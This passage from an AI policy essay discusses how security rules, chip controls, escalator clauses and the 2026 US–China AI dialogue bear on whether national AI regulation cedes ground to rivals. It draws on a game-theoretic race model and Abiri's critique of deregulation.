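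In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises this to 13.5 months, while halving diffusion from the leader raises it to 14.9 months. Better security can therefore delay followers more than chip controls can, if followers learn as much from the leader as Gan assumes. A mandate could require developers to protect their models from theft and limit the mass collection of the models' answers. Such a rule burdens the leader, but it could slow outsiders more, which is the opposite of what critics of regulation expect. The rule should leave developers free to share safety methods, because a follower that adopts them is less dangerous.

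Chip controls can both help and hurt an agreement. A follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, which gives inspectors more time. But it also expects to do worse in a race. In Gan's game this makes cheating more tempting, because obeying an agreement leaves the follower with a smaller share, while a successful breakout is worth as much as before. If the leader would win 55 percent of control in a race instead of half, the agreement ends at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. The United States could offer licensed chips, in data centres open to inspection, in return for accepting limits. That would work like the protocol's fund, though inspectors would lose some of the time that the controls had given them.

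#### Clauses that relax a rule

A law can also loosen its limits if rivals get too close. Anthropic's 2026 policy applies this idea by making some protections depend on what competitors do. The naval treaties of the 1930s had "escalator" clauses for the same purpose. After Japan left, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty limiting battleships to 35,000 tons. In 1938 they raised the limit to 45,000 tons because Japan wouldn't disclose what it was building.

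Such a clause can reassure a domestic firm that the government won't hold it back while a foreign rival overtakes it. If the rival knows about the clause and prefers a slower race, it also has a reason to limit its own pace. But if the rival is already racing for its own reasons, the clause only sets an end date for the rule.

The trigger must not depend on one benchmark. If a law relaxed its limits whenever the measured lead fell below three months, ordinary measurement error could set off the change while the true lead was six months. Domestic firms would also have an incentive to exaggerate foreign progress. A better clause would require several independent measures to show a reduced lead over two successive quarters, then shorten the delay in steps and restore it if the lead recovered. It would leave incident reporting and security requirements in place, since those slow developers only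 slightly.

#### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between the United States and China would deal with the objection most directly. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to start talks on AI safety at a Beijing summit in May 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they established a regular dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would disclose.

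In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

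It is unclear whether the dialogue has continued. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said both sides had confirmed another round for 27 November. But in December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

The same article reports that senior Chinese AI figures at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." But he supported restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Another participant, Gong Ke, wanted mandatory incident reporting and a shared definition of an AI accident. These positions could allow an agreement on specific dangers, but not yet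 a general limit on the speed of development.

Verification is a larger obstacle. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to its developers' confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty. It considers an enforceable agreement politically untenable for both countries at present. A first agreement might begin with counting chips and measuring data centres' power use, which would reveal less confidential information than inspecting models.

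The incident channel is a more modest test. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A domestic mandate would help an international agreement, because a government can't promise to pass on reports it never receives. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the law professor Gilad Abiri, proposes that the talks next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

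### Fear of rivals as a reason to deregulate

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also attacks the broader idea that a country must drop its safety rules to stay ahead. It calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that the idea rests on three assumptions: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country safer.

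Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures, from a 2025 report, are now out of date, but a lead of four to eight months is still short. This argument weakens if AI soon speeds up its own development. In Gan's scenario, the last three months of an 18-month takeoff bring as much progress as the first 15, so a lead of a few months at the end could matter a great deal.

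The evidence that regulation needn't slow innovation comes mostly from environmental rules. Abiri cites a review of that research which found generally small effects on competitiveness, and argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. That is plausible for requirements to publish a framework or report incidents. But a ten-week delay before each release is a direct loss of time, whatever the effects of environmental rules have been.

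The security argument is the strongest of the three. A country's own models can help criminals attack its hospitals or make biological weapons, whichever country is ahead, and a model that escapes human control is dangerous to the country that built it. If both countries drop their safeguards to gain a few months, neither gains on the other and both face the added danger. In Gan's payoffs, each country gets 1.0 from this race instead of 2.5.

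But the same payoffs show why the fear persists. A country whose rival is certain to race gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by racing too. At least on these numbers, fear of a rival can be a reason not to pause alone for long. It is a poor reason to drop rules that cause delays of days rather than months, or rules that keep a rival from stealing the leader's work. A legislator who hears that a bill would let China win should ask how many weeks of delay it would cause, and compare that delay with the lead and with how much of the lead followers could close through their own research.
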